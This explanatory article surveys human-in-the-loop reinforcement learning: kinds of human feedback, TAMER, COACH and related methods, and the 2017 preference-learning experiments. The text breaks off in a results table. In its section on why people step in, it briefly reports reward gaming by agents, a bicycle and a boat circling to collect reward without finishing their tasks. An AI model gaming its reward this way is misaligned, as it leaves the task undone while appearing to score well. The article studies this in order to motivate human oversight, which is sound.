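# Human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning: the kinds of human feedback and why they demand so much human effort

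## Reinforcement learning, its human teachers and how their effort is counted

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person, the teacher, takes part while the agent learns by approving or disapproving of what it does, choosing the better of two attempts, showing it how to do the task, or stopping it. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed teaching a machine much as one teaches a child, and to John McCarthy's "Advice Taker" of 1959, a proposed system that would learn from what people told it. The best-known product of the method is ChatGPT, which *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) counts among the most important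 applications of reinforcement learning in 2022.

### Learning from reward

Suppose a cleaning robot has to cross a room, divided into squares, to reach its charging dock, and a rug lies in the way. (The room is a variant of a small grid world in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020); the numbers here are invented.) The robot's state is the square it stands on, and its actions are the moves up, down, left and right. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. After every move it receives a reward, a number given by the reward function, which scores how good each action or outcome is and so defines the task. The reward is 10 for reaching the dock and −1 for each rug square.

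What the agent tries to maximise is the sum of all the rewards still to come, which researchers call the return. They usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9 and three rug squares between the robot and the dock, the straight route takes four moves and returns −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. The detour takes six moves on bare floor and returns 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.90, so the robot should take it. If the penalty for a rug square drops from 1 to 0.4, the straight route becomes better, by 6.21 to 5.90. This one change to the reward function changes the best policy, even though the robot and the room stay the same.

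At the start the robot has none of this arithmetic and must learn by trial. In Q-learning, a standard method, it keeps an estimate Q(s,a) of the return it will get if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can from then on. After each move it adjusts the estimate:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s′ is the square the robot has landed on, the maximum is taken over the actions available there, and α sets the size of the adjustment. Suppose every estimate starts at zero and α is 0.5. When the robot first reaches the dock by way of the bare floor, the estimate for its last move rises to 5, and the earlier moves stay at zero. If it takes the same route again, the last move rises to 7.5 and the one before it to 2.25. The value of the dock spreads back one square per run, so even a small room can take thousands of moves. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) write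 in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that learning a video game may take millions of training samples.

Spreading value backwards is one way of handling credit assignment, or working out which earlier action a reward or a piece of feedback refers to. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out that in the game of Pong, the error that loses a point often occurs hundreds of frames before the loss. The same problem arises with human feedback. If the teacher says "no" as the robot rolls onto the rug, the teacher might be objecting to that move or to the turn two squares earlier.

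A second difficulty is distribution shift, in which the agent meets different situations as its policy changes. For example, if a robot bumps around in corners at first but learns to keep to the edge of the rug, a hundred human judgments about corners become of little use to it. Saunders and colleagues, who trained a program to imitate a person's decisions about which actions to block, suggest bringing the person back for further rounds as the situations start to change.

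### Why people step in

Taylor (2023) argues in *Reinforcement Learning Requires Human-in-the-Loop Framing and Approaches* that people are in one sense always in the loop, because somebody picks the problem, lists the actions, writes the reward function and decides when the agent is ready for use. A narrower question is why people should keep helping once the agent has started learning.

The main reason is that the reward function is hard to write. The rug's reward function needed only two numbers, and one of them was easy to get wrong. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what function would suit a household robot or a car in a busy city. A bad reward function can slow the agent down and also lead to unwanted behaviour, because the agent will find whatever scores highest. Taylor mentions a bicycle that rode in circles and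 a boat that kept circling to collect reward without finishing its task.

People can recognise some goals, such as a tidy room or a helpful answer, even when they cannot specify them. A teacher who can only recognise success can still help train an agent, because judging a performance is easier than doing the task. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents trained on approval and disapproval became better at the task than their trainers.

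The other reasons have to do with trial and error. Exploration may be slow, and a teacher can speed it up by leading the agent to the reward. Exploration may also be dangerous. Saunders and colleagues argue that an agent with no model of its surroundings cannot learn to avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action or one like it. Such mistakes are harmless in a video game but unacceptable in a car, even at the start of training.

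These reasons give the teacher one of two jobs. In the first, the feedback is the only definition of the task. In the second, a reward already exists, and the teacher speeds up the learning or keeps it safe. The second job tends to need less human data, as *CueLearner* (2025) observes, because the environment supplies part of the signal. Kaufmann and colleagues use the name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" only for the first job.

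### The kinds of feedback

One request to the teacher is a query, and one recorded answer is a label. Labels come in several forms.

| Kind of feedback | What the teacher does | What the agent receives | What skill the teacher needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluative feedback | Watches the agent and approves, disapproves or gives a score | A sign or number for a recent action or stretch of behaviour | Judging the task; no need to be able to do it |
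| Comparisons and rankings | Looks at two or more behaviours and picks the better, or puts them in order | An order, usually without a measure of how much better | Telling better from worse side by side |
| Demonstrations | Performs the task | A record of situations, usually with the action taken in each | Doing the task well, often through the agent's own controls |
| Interventions | Blocks the agent or takes control while it is running | A mark against the blocked action and, after a takeover, the teacher's own actions | Seeing trouble in time; for a takeover, also steering out of it |
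| Corrections | Supplies a better action or behaviour in place of the agent's own | The better version, often alongside the original | Knowing what the agent should have done |
| Advice in words | Speaks or writes an instruction, rule or comment | A sentence that software must translate into actions, limits or rewards | Knowing the task and being able to put it into words |
| Implicit signals | Uses the product, or simply watches | Clicks, facial expressions or brain activity that software must interpret | None beyond ordinary use, though brain signals require a recording device |

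Who can teach depends on the last column. In Taylor's example, a pilot can demonstrate how to fly a plane, while a layperson can still give approval or say which of two flights looked better. Intervening can take less skill than it seems to. Saunders and colleagues chose dangers the agent could escape at the last moment, so their overseers needed no skill at the games.

Some methods fall between the rows of the table. *CueLearner* uses "relative feedback", where the teacher answers a multiple-choice question about how to improve an action, without naming the best one. For the rug robot, the answer might be "more to the left". This gives more information than a thumbs-down, and the teacher does not have to work out the right move.

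Three surveys have tried to classify the whole field, and they divide it differently. Najar and Chetouani define advice as any message the teacher can communicate without performing the task, which excludes demonstrations. Advice can be general, such as "keep off rugs" given in advance, or contextual, meaning tied to a particular moment. Contextual advice is called guidance if it concerns the next action and feedback if it concerns a past one. Feedback either evaluates or corrects, and comparisons count as evaluation.

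Kaufmann and colleagues describe each kind of feedback by six attributes instead of placing it in a tree: how many behaviours the teacher judges at once; whether the teacher watches, acts or shares control; how long a stretch of behaviour the feedback covers; whether it concerns the behaviour itself or some feature of it; whether the teacher gives it deliberately; and with what intent. They focus on feedback that trains a reward model, a learned substitute for the reward function. The model predicts the teacher's judgments, so it can score millions of actions that no person will look at. They include demonstrations only as a way to initialise the reward model.

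Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) surveyed 141 papers in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* and identified nine dimensions of feedback. Three describe the teacher: their intent, whether they express the feedback explicitly or implicitly, and whether they volunteer it or answer a query. Three describe the target of the feedback: whether the teacher judges it alone or against another; whether it is a piece of behaviour, a feature, or the feedback situation itself; and whether it happened or is hypothetical. The last three matter for training the reward model: the length of behaviour covered, the number of possible answers, and whether the feedback is the only learning signal. The scheme includes demonstrations, gaze and facial reactions as forms of feedback.

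The surveys even disagree about whether ordinary speech is explicit or implicit feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues call it explicit because the speaker means to say something. Metz and colleagues list it as implicit. They define that dimension by whether the person acts deliberately, but their formal definition tests whether software needs a model to interpret the signal, and words do need one. The meaning of "correction" also varies. Kaufmann and colleagues use it for improvements made after the event, when the agent's full original behaviour is on record; with an intervention, one can only estimate what the agent would have done next. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply the word to any negative signal about a robot's behaviour, even a single binary input. Most other authors would call that evaluative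 feedback.

### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues propose a reading that covers nearly all of the table. Whatever the teacher does, treat it as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick the option with the higher reward. Two ingredients are then necessary: the set of options, and a "grounding" that translates each option into a behaviour of the robot. The probability that the teacher picks option c is

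P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that c stands for and the sum runs over all the options. The number β expresses how reliably the teacher chooses. At zero the choice is random, and as β grows the teacher almost never picks the worse option.

In a comparison, the teacher sees the robot's two routes and prefers the way round. If each rug square really costs 1, the way round returns 5.90 and the straight route 4.58, and with β at 1 the formula gives a 79% chance of this answer. If the teacher does not care about the rug, the straight route returns 7.29 and the chance falls to 20%. A robot that began with even odds between these two reward functions should now put about 80% on the one that protects the rug. A second, independent answer of the same kind would raise that to 94%. The robot learns nothing about the dock from either answer, because both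 routes end there. It would learn more from a demonstration, since the teacher could have driven anywhere in the room and chose to finish at the dock.

Reading feedback as a choice is most useful where the options are hidden. A person who switches the robot off could have left it alone, so switching it off implies that they preferred its path so far, followed by standing still, to the path it was about to take. On this reading, disapproval means that the teacher had expected a better path than the one the robot took, which fits studies showing that people reward and punish relative to their expectations. Instructions can be read the same way. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with not moving at all, but somebody who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. Even an untrodden carpet is evidence of what people want, because they must have chosen to walk around it.

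Expressing every kind of feedback in the same terms lets a program combine them and choose which to request. In Jeon and colleagues' test environments, demonstrations were the most informative feedback to request early on, while comparisons were the most informative later, for fine-tuning. That order may depend on the teacher. Kaufmann and colleagues cite work in which demonstrations were more informative from highly reliable teachers, and comparisons were more informative from less reliable ones.

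The choice model has weak points, several of which Jeon and colleagues concede. The designer has to guess the hidden options and may guess wrong, and with a wrong model of the person the robot can infer a worse reward function than an engineer would have written by hand. The value of β is also hard to find. One method estimates it from a practice task whose reward function is already known, which does not help with most real tasks. The deepest objection, from psychology, is that the formula assumes the teacher has a stable reward function, whereas research that Kaufmann and colleagues review indicates that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that their answers vary with how they are asked. The model is still a good account of what a label would mean if the teacher were consistent, but experiments are needed to find out how consistent teachers are.

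### Counting the effort

The formula for choices has no term for the teacher's time. For that a simpler sum will do:

human effort = (number of labels × time per label) + watching time

Watching time is time the teacher spends paying attention without giving feedback. Suppose the rug robot could be trained in two ways. In one, the teacher answers 200 comparisons whenever convenient, at five seconds each, and finishes in under 17 minutes. In the other, the teacher watches the robot for an hour and presses a "bad" button 20 times, at one second per press. The second method uses a tenth as many labels but takes more than three times as long.

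The first half of the sum is already in use. *Trial without Error* is about blocking dangerous actions, and a later paper on the same problem, *Look Before You Leap* (2021), calculates oversight time as the time per label multiplied by the number of training samples. Each judgment took about 0.1 seconds, and the oversight lasted about three hours for two simple simulated tasks and five for a harder one. At that rate, people made about 108,000 and 180,000 judgments. Almost any of these could be silent approval. Researchers can count that silence as either labels or watching time, as long as they count each second only once.

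People need a minimum amount of time to label each move accurately. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020) describes a test in which people watched an agent move through a maze and pressed one key for a correct move and another for a wrong one. The agent was right 80% of the time. As the time between moves fell from 1.5 seconds to 1.0 and then 0.5, people labeled both correct and wrong moves less accurately. The experimenters took this as a reason to read error signals from the brain instead.

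How long a teacher must watch the agent depends on who initiates the feedback. A teacher who answers stored queries need not be there while the agent runs, but one who must step in at the right moment has to keep watching. In most robot systems built on intervention, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), the operator monitors the robot, decides when to intervene and supplies the corrective action. This attention can produce better labels. Coroiu and colleagues had people in virtual reality rate how a robot moved around them, some when the system prompted them and others whenever they wished. The volunteered feedback matched people's sense of safety more closely than the prompted feedback did.

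Metz and colleagues list mental load and required knowledge alongside time as parts of the human burden, and an hour of a pilot's time costs more than an hour of a layperson's. Published figures are even less complete. Of the 20 robot studies that Coroiu and colleagues reviewed, eight counted the pieces of feedback and five measured mental load, typically with the NASA TLX, a standard questionnaire. Many other experiments rely on a simulated teacher, a program that uses a known reward function to answer queries. These experiments give an exact count of labels but don't show how long a person would have needed to provide them.

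## Approval and disapproval: TAMER and the game of Tetris

Evaluative feedback takes very little effort to give, since a teacher can press one key for "good" and another for "bad". The best-known method for learning from it is TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), which Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. They wanted people who cannot program to be able to train an agent, and to do so in a handful of attempts, because failed attempts are expensive for something like a self-driving car. A TAMER agent learns only from the teacher's key presses and does not receive the game's own score.

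### How TAMER turns key presses into actions

The agent keeps a model, written Ĥ(s,a), that predicts how much the teacher will approve of action a in state s. At every time step it checks whether the teacher has pressed a key and, if so, corrects the model. Then it takes the action with the highest predicted approval.

In Knox and Stone's version, the model multiplies each feature of the situation by a weight and adds up the results. When a signal h arrives, each weight changes by

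change in weight = α × (h − predicted approval) × feature

where α sets the size of the adjustment. For the cleaning robot, suppose one feature is 1 for any move onto a rug square and 0 for any other move. If α is 0.5 and the weight starts at zero, a first "bad" (h = −1) lowers the weight to −0.5, and a second lowers it to −0.75. After a single key press the robot already prefers bare floor everywhere in the room, including places it has never visited.

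The agent looks only one action ahead. Q-learning has to pass the value of reaching the dock back to earlier positions in the room, but Knox and Stone argue that an attentive teacher has already taken later consequences into account. Somebody who praises the robot for turning away from the rug has considered where the turn leads, so the agent can treat the praise as a measure of how good the turn is.

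Adding up future praise could even do harm. If the teacher praises every step towards the dock and ignores every step back, a robot that maximised total praise could shuffle back and forth forever. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier research in which such loops led to unintended behaviour. A review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), says the central theoretical contribution of this line of work was to recognise that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

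TAMER agents can usually do without random exploration too. A good teacher keeps disapproving of a bad action until the agent predicts less approval for it than for some other action, which the agent then tries. This fails if the teacher does not know about a good action.

### Silence and delay

When the teacher presses nothing, the agent does not update its model. Knox and Stone reason that the teacher may have stopped paying attention, or may have quit because the agent is already good enough. If the agent treated silence as a score of zero, it would gradually forget what it had learned whenever the teacher stopped giving feedback. With α at 0.5, a move's predicted approval would drop from 0.8 to 0.4 after one silent step.

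Skipping the update when the teacher is silent also discards information. Some teachers praise every correct move and never scold, so their silence suggests a mistake, while silence from teachers who only scold suggests that the move was fine. *Learning Something from Nothing* argues that agents should account for these differences, and discusses a probabilistic model that covers missing feedback as well as praise and punishment. It also recommends treating feedback as a category rather than a number.

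The teacher's delay in responding is a problem in fast tasks. A Tetris agent places less than one piece per second, which leaves the teacher time to judge each placement. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the agent acts about every 0.15 seconds. By the time the teacher reacts to one action, the agent has already acted again. Knox and Stone therefore divide the credit for each key press among the recent steps, with each step's share equal to the probability that the teacher was responding to it.

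For Mountain Car they assumed that the delay was equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. This window is 0.4 seconds long, so a step's credit is the time it spent inside the window divided by 0.4. If the key press comes at the end of a step, the credits are:

| Step | Time before the key press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 s | none | 0 |
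| One earlier | 0.15 to 0.30 s | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Two earlier | 0.30 to 0.45 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Three earlier | 0.45 to 0.60 s | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The agent mixes the features of the four steps in these proportions and corrects its model's prediction for the mixture. Suppose each step has one feature of its own, all the predictions are zero and α is 0.2. A press of "good" raises the four weights by 0, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.075. Some credit nearly always goes to a step the teacher did not mean, but over many presses the step that earned the praise should receive the most.

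### Tetris and Mountain Car

In Tetris, the player stacks falling pieces, and every complete row, or line, disappears. Nine people each trained an agent to clear as many lines as possible. Each person had two practice runs, and Knox and Stone reported the results of the third run. In both the Tetris and Mountain Car experiments, at least a quarter of the teachers could not program.

By the third game the agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. Knox and Stone compared this with published results for agents that learned without a teacher:

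| Method | Lines at game 3 | Lines at peak | Games to reach peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 65.89 | 65.89 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

Policy iteration learned nothing in its first 100 games, and the last two methods learned nothing in their first 500. But with enough games, the genetic algorithm cleared almost 9,000 times as many lines as the TAMER agents.

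The teachers' behaviour accounts for part of this gap. Most stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they did not think they could train the agent to play any better. Without feedback, the agent's policy stayed fixed. Its scores still varied because Tetris is partly luck, and one agent cleared 809 lines in a single game. An agent that learns only from approval stops improving when its teacher is satisfied or gives up, whereas an agent with access to the game's score can keep improving for thousands of games.

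Training the Tetris agent took little human effort. In their instructions to the teachers, Knox and Stone estimated about 10 minutes for practice and 15 for the real experiment. TAMER therefore suits tasks where it is easier to provide a few minutes of human attention than to tolerate thousands of failures.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents in three runs of 20 attempts each. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, a relative of Q-learning, one tuned to do well after 3 attempts and the other after 20. On average, the TAMER agents consistently beat the first version. They beat the second for the first five attempts, after which the two performed about equally well. Results varied widely between teachers. Agents with the best five teachers consistently beat both versions of Sarsa, while agents with the worst five did somewhat worse than the version tuned for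 20 attempts. Some of this difference may be luck, since Knox and Stone picked the best and worst teachers using results from the same runs. Technical training did not explain the difference, because the four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other fifteen.

Li, Hung and Whiteson later tested the method with a much larger group at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. There, 561 visitors, 352 of them children, trained agents to play Infinite Mario, a game based on the Nintendo series. Agents learned to play successfully from both adults and children.

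### Learning from the screen: Deep TAMER

Knox and Stone's agents relied on hand-designed features. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2018) replaced these with a neural network that processes screen images. They chose the Atari game Bowling, in which the player positions a character, releases the ball and can make it curve once on its way to the pins. The network's input was the last two screens, or 51,200 numbers, which is far too many to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback given by key presses.

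Two changes made the problem manageable. Before teaching began, Warnell and colleagues used recordings of random play to train part of the network to compress the screens into 100 numbers, which took no human time. They also stored the signals that teachers gave by pressing keys, so that the agent could reuse them. Teachers gave a signal about once every 25 time steps, while the agent updated its model from stored signals every 10. Each signal could therefore contribute to many updates, whereas the original TAMER used it only once.

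Nine people played two games, practised teaching for 10 minutes and then trained an agent for 15, giving roughly 1,000 signals each. The agents' average score exceeded their teachers' after seven minutes and a professional game tester's by the end, when six of the nine agents played better than their own trainers. Nine other people used the original TAMER on the same screens, and their agents learned nothing useful. Deep reinforcement learning without a teacher failed to learn a successful policy after 50 to 100 million steps, probably because the game's own reward is so rare.

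The delays were much longer than in Mountain Car. Teachers tended to wait until the pins fell, two to four seconds after the throw or spin that mattered. Warnell and colleagues compared spreading credit evenly over roughly the last four seconds with using a curve, suggested by Knox and Stone, that peaks well under a second before the key press. Agents learned better with the even spread, which places a little over half of the credit on events more than two seconds old, compared with about 1% for the curve. Reaction time is only part of the delay, since people may also wait to see how an action turns out. A delay setting that works for one task can miss the relevant action in another.

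Warnell and colleagues tested only one game and did not search for better settings, because human data was too hard to collect.

### The same step, praised and punished

TAMER assumes that a teacher's opinion of each action stays fixed. Knox and Stone suspected that teachers would instead expect more as the agent improved. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this idea by asking people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. After each step, the teacher set a slider anywhere from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats).

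The researchers had programmed all three of the dog's walks, so it was not really learning. Some teachers first saw it walk straight through the green squares twice, others saw it take a safe but roundabout route twice, and a third group saw it take the best route twice. On the third walk, every dog took the roundabout route. Teachers who had seen the dog walk through the green squares gave the first step of this walk a median score of 24. The median was −23.5 among those who had already seen the roundabout route, and −18 among those who had seen the best one. The teachers judged the same step by comparing it with what the dog had done before.

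Reinforcement learning has a name for this comparison. The advantage of an action is the return the agent can expect from it, minus the return it can expect from its current policy:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Suppose three moves have expected returns of 2, 5 and 6. The second move has an advantage of 3 while the agent nearly always chooses the first, so it deserves praise. Its advantage falls to −1 once the agent has learned to choose the third, and it then deserves disapproval. The third move's advantage shrinks to zero as the move becomes a habit, so the teacher can stop praising it.

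MacGlashan and colleagues built COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), an algorithm based on this idea. Each signal directly makes recent actions more or less likely, in proportion to the signal's size, without a model of approval. Silence changes nothing, which suits a teacher who stops giving feedback once the agent behaves as expected.

The researchers tested COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The teacher, one of the researchers, could give feedback of −1, +1 or +4. Feedback of −1 or +1 affected mainly the last second or so of behaviour, while +4 affected behaviour going back minutes. The robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each, including the time to check that they worked. In one case the teacher first trained the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to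 a cylinder, and then gave +4 to reinforce the whole approach. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

TAMER learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget them. MacGlashan and colleagues showed why by rewarding the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near the ball, which led TAMER to predict a high score for staying. Later they rewarded it just once for staying. That single reward, though positive, was smaller than the prediction, so the prediction fell and the robot drove off.

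The robot test had only one teacher, who knew the algorithm well. MacGlashan and colleagues showed that if the feedback equals the advantage, learning converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. But Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including feedback equal to the advantage. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges for all three. The dog experiment does not depend on either convergence result, and its finding is a problem for any method that assumes fixed standards.

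### Irregular feedback and a teacher who leaves

If the environment provides a reward, the agent does not have to rely on the teacher alone. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined Deep TAMER with a deep Q-network, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network. The agent learns Q from the environment's reward and Ĥ from the teacher, and takes the action with the highest value of

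α_q Q(s,a) + α_h Ĥ(s,a)

The two α's determine how much each estimate counts. The teacher's weight shrinks slightly at every step, so human feedback guides early exploration and the environment's reward dominates later.

Arakawa and colleagues tested how well this would work with realistic feedback, which they described as binary, delayed, irregular and likely to end before the agent has finished learning. They used a simulated teacher in a maze and in a taxi game where the agent must fetch and deliver a passenger. The simulated teacher approved of moves that brought the agent closer to its target and disapproved of the rest. Its feedback could arrive up to two steps late, be missing at random, and stop altogether after 30 attempts.

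Adding the feedback to the environment's reward helped when there was no delay, but with a delay it did no better than having no teacher. Deep TAMER did particularly badly when feedback was rare, and it stopped improving once the feedback ended. DQN-TAMER learned fastest and handled interruptions best. The researchers also trained a small robot car in a real maze, using software that read a person's facial expressions. A happy expression counted as approval, and expressions such as anger or disgust counted as disapproval. The car learned even though the software misread about 15% of the expressions.

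Apart from the car results, this evidence comes from simulated feedback, which, unlike a person's, does not change with fatigue or rising standards. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) warns that methods tested only on simulated feedback may fail when real people are inconsistent or biased.

### Scores or thumbs

Most of these systems offer the teacher two or three buttons. A score from 0 to 10 could carry more information, but researchers have often avoided scores because they expected them to be noisy. Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023), in *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, tested this with 90 crowdworkers. Half rated clips of a robot arm trying to press a button as good or bad, and the other half gave scores. Everyone rated 200 three-second clips, without being told that the second hundred were identical to the first.

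People who rated clips as good or bad gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. People who gave scores repeated the exact number only 25.2% of the time, but 77.7% of their second scores were within two points of the first. Two scores are less likely to be that close by chance (about 40% of the time) than two good-or-bad ratings are to match (50%).

People's standards shifted with both kinds of feedback. For 74 of the 90 people, the average rating changed by more than a twentieth of the scale between the two halves, usually upward. People also used the scale differently. A typical scorer's pattern of answers differed significantly from those of 84% of the other scorers. Among people choosing between good and bad, the figure was 58%.

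Scores took hardly any extra time. The average session lasted 29 minutes and 56 seconds with scores and 29 minutes and 22 seconds without. Either way, each label took about nine seconds, including the instructions and the clip.

Yu and colleagues wrote a filter called STEADY (Stabilizing TEacher Assessment DYnamics), which sorts each person's scores into a positive and a negative group, keeping the two as far apart as possible. A 6 can therefore count as disapproval from a generous teacher and approval from a strict one. The filter then gives more weight to scores that clearly belong to one group. The researchers trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback and ran it on the real robot. With STEADY, the average return was 4.22 higher than with good-or-bad feedback and 5.12 higher than with raw scores, on a scale from −50 to 14. Scores were therefore more useful than good-or-bad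 feedback only after the filter had adjusted for the person who gave them.

### Differences between teachers

The gap between the best and worst Mountain Car teachers raised the question of what makes a good teacher. *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) studied 50 adults with no training in the tasks or the algorithm. They rated the agent continuously for up to ten minutes per game by moving a mouse over a scale instead of pressing keys. The games were a modified Bowling, a search for treasure in a maze, and hide-and-seek. The program shifted the ratings back by a fixed delay of one or two seconds and added them to the environment's reward. Meanwhile, a neural network learned to imitate each teacher so that it could take over for another ten minutes after the person stopped.

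In the two maze games, this raised the success rate by up to 30% compared with the same algorithm without a teacher. In Bowling, all the methods performed about equally well.

Before the training, the participants took six short cognitive tests. Those with higher scores tended to produce better agents, and the strongest predictors were two puzzles about rotating shapes and fitting them together. Participants with quicker reflexes tended to get better results in hide-and-seek, where slow feedback may be attached to the wrong action. *CREW* (2024) reports the same tendency for people using a version of Deep TAMER, although only the treasure hunt showed a strong statistical link. These correlations do not explain what the better teachers did differently.

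Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, re-examined the ratings from these 50 people and found that the same person often gave very different ratings to behaviour that looked nearly the same, especially in the maze games. They think teachers reward exploration early on and later expect the agent to head for the goal. Their plots show the inconsistency clearly, but lapses of attention could produce a similar pattern.

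To fix this, they turned the ratings into comparisons, which depend only on which of two behaviours the teacher rated higher. The program compares only ratings from the same five seconds, during which the teacher's standard has little time to change, and treats small differences as ties. Ten ratings yield 45 pairs, with no extra work for the teacher. Agents trained on the comparisons outperformed those trained on the original ratings when the feedback was good. When it was poor, combining all the teachers' models by a vote helped. In the more complex tasks, agents trained on the vote beat those trained on a detailed reward function written by experts. However, the vote requires feedback from dozens of people.

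### Volunteered and requested feedback

All these methods leave open whether the teacher or the system should decide when feedback is due. Coroiu and colleagues compared the two arrangements in virtual reality and also measured the burden each placed on participants. The participants sorted crates by colour while a robot fetched and carried for them. They could give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on whether the robot kept enough distance from the people and robots around it. In one group the question popped up after every third delivery, while people in the other group could open it whenever they wished.

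The requests produced more labels, an average of 9.22 per person against 5.24, in sessions of at most 15 minutes. Coroiu and colleagues found no credible difference between the groups in mental load or in the time spent on each answer, and concluded that requests yield more data without additional effort. But with only 44 people, they could have missed a moderate difference in mental load. They also did not measure how long people spent watching the robot.

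The additional labels were less informative. When the system asked for feedback, 93% of the answers were positive, compared with 78% when people volunteered it. People who volunteered feedback gave a larger share of thumbs-up if they felt safer, but the sense of safety barely predicted the answers people gave on request. This may be partly because the question appeared just after the robot had successfully completed a delivery. The robots also stopped automatically one metre from anyone, so the distance was always sufficient in a literal sense.

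Four other people completed the session without giving any feedback. The researchers left them out of the analysis, so the averages don't reflect people who volunteer nothing. A robot that relied on volunteered feedback would have nothing to learn from these people.

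## Choosing between two clips: the backflip and Atari experiments of 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari players using human comparisons between two clips instead of approval and disapproval. The agents received no reward from the environment. The best-known one, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons.

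The main difficulty was that deep reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no teacher can approve or disapprove for that long. The TAMER experiments avoided this problem by using tasks that an agent could learn quickly. Christiano and colleagues instead asked people to judge a small sample of the agent's behaviour, trained a reward model on their answers, and used the model to score the rest.

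### Three processes at once

The system runs three processes in parallel:

1. The agent acts in the game or simulator and adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and sends them to a person, who chooses the better clip.
3. A second program fits the reward model to the answers collected so far and passes the updated model to the agent.

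The teacher can also answer "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, while "can't tell" removes the pair from the data.

Christiano and colleagues hid the hints about the task that games and simulators contain. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also let an attempt continue after a robot fell over, because ending it could have taught the agent that falling was bad.

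### From answers to rewards

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a predicted reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of these rewards over the first and second clips, the probability that the teacher prefers the first is

P(first) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the formula for feedback as a choice, with two options and β set to 1. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model. Elo chess ratings work similarly, using the difference between two players' ratings to predict who will win. If the predicted rewards sum to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the formula gives 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 73% chance that the teacher will prefer the first. Sums of 102 and 101 would give the same result. Because comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, the researchers rescaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a fixed spread.

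People sometimes press the wrong key even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which lowers the 73% to 0.9 × 73% + 5% = 71%.

For each answer, the program gives the model a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to that answer. In the example, the penalty is 0.35 if the teacher picks the first clip and 1.23 if the teacher picks the second. The program adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty, which tends to raise the predicted reward for whatever the preferred clips contain. The allowance for random answers limits how much one mistake can distort the model. If the two clips' predicted rewards summed to 10 and 0 and the teacher picked the second by mistake, the penalty would be about 3 with the allowance and 10 without it.

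The teacher never says which moment made a clip better. The model has to infer this from many comparisons, so credit assignment is still necessary. But the teacher's reaction time, which caused trouble for TAMER, no longer matters, because an answer refers to the same two clips however long the teacher takes.

### Answers, hours and dollars

Contractors gave most of the feedback on the standard tasks after reading a short description of each one. The researchers taught the new behaviours, for which no reward function existed.

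| Task | Human answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight standard tasks with simulated robots | 700 per task | Close to agents trained on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, with large differences between them |
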